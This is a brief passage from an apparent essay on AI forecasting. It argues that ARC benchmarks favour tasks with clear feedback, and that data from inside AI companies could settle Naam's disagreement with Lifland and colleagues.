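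The selection effect also applies to ARC. Every puzzle has an exact answer and every game has a definite win, so a model gets the clear feedback that Naam considers rare in real research. Better data from inside the companies, unlike higher scores on the existing ARC benchmarks, could settle much of his disagreement with Lifland and colleagues.
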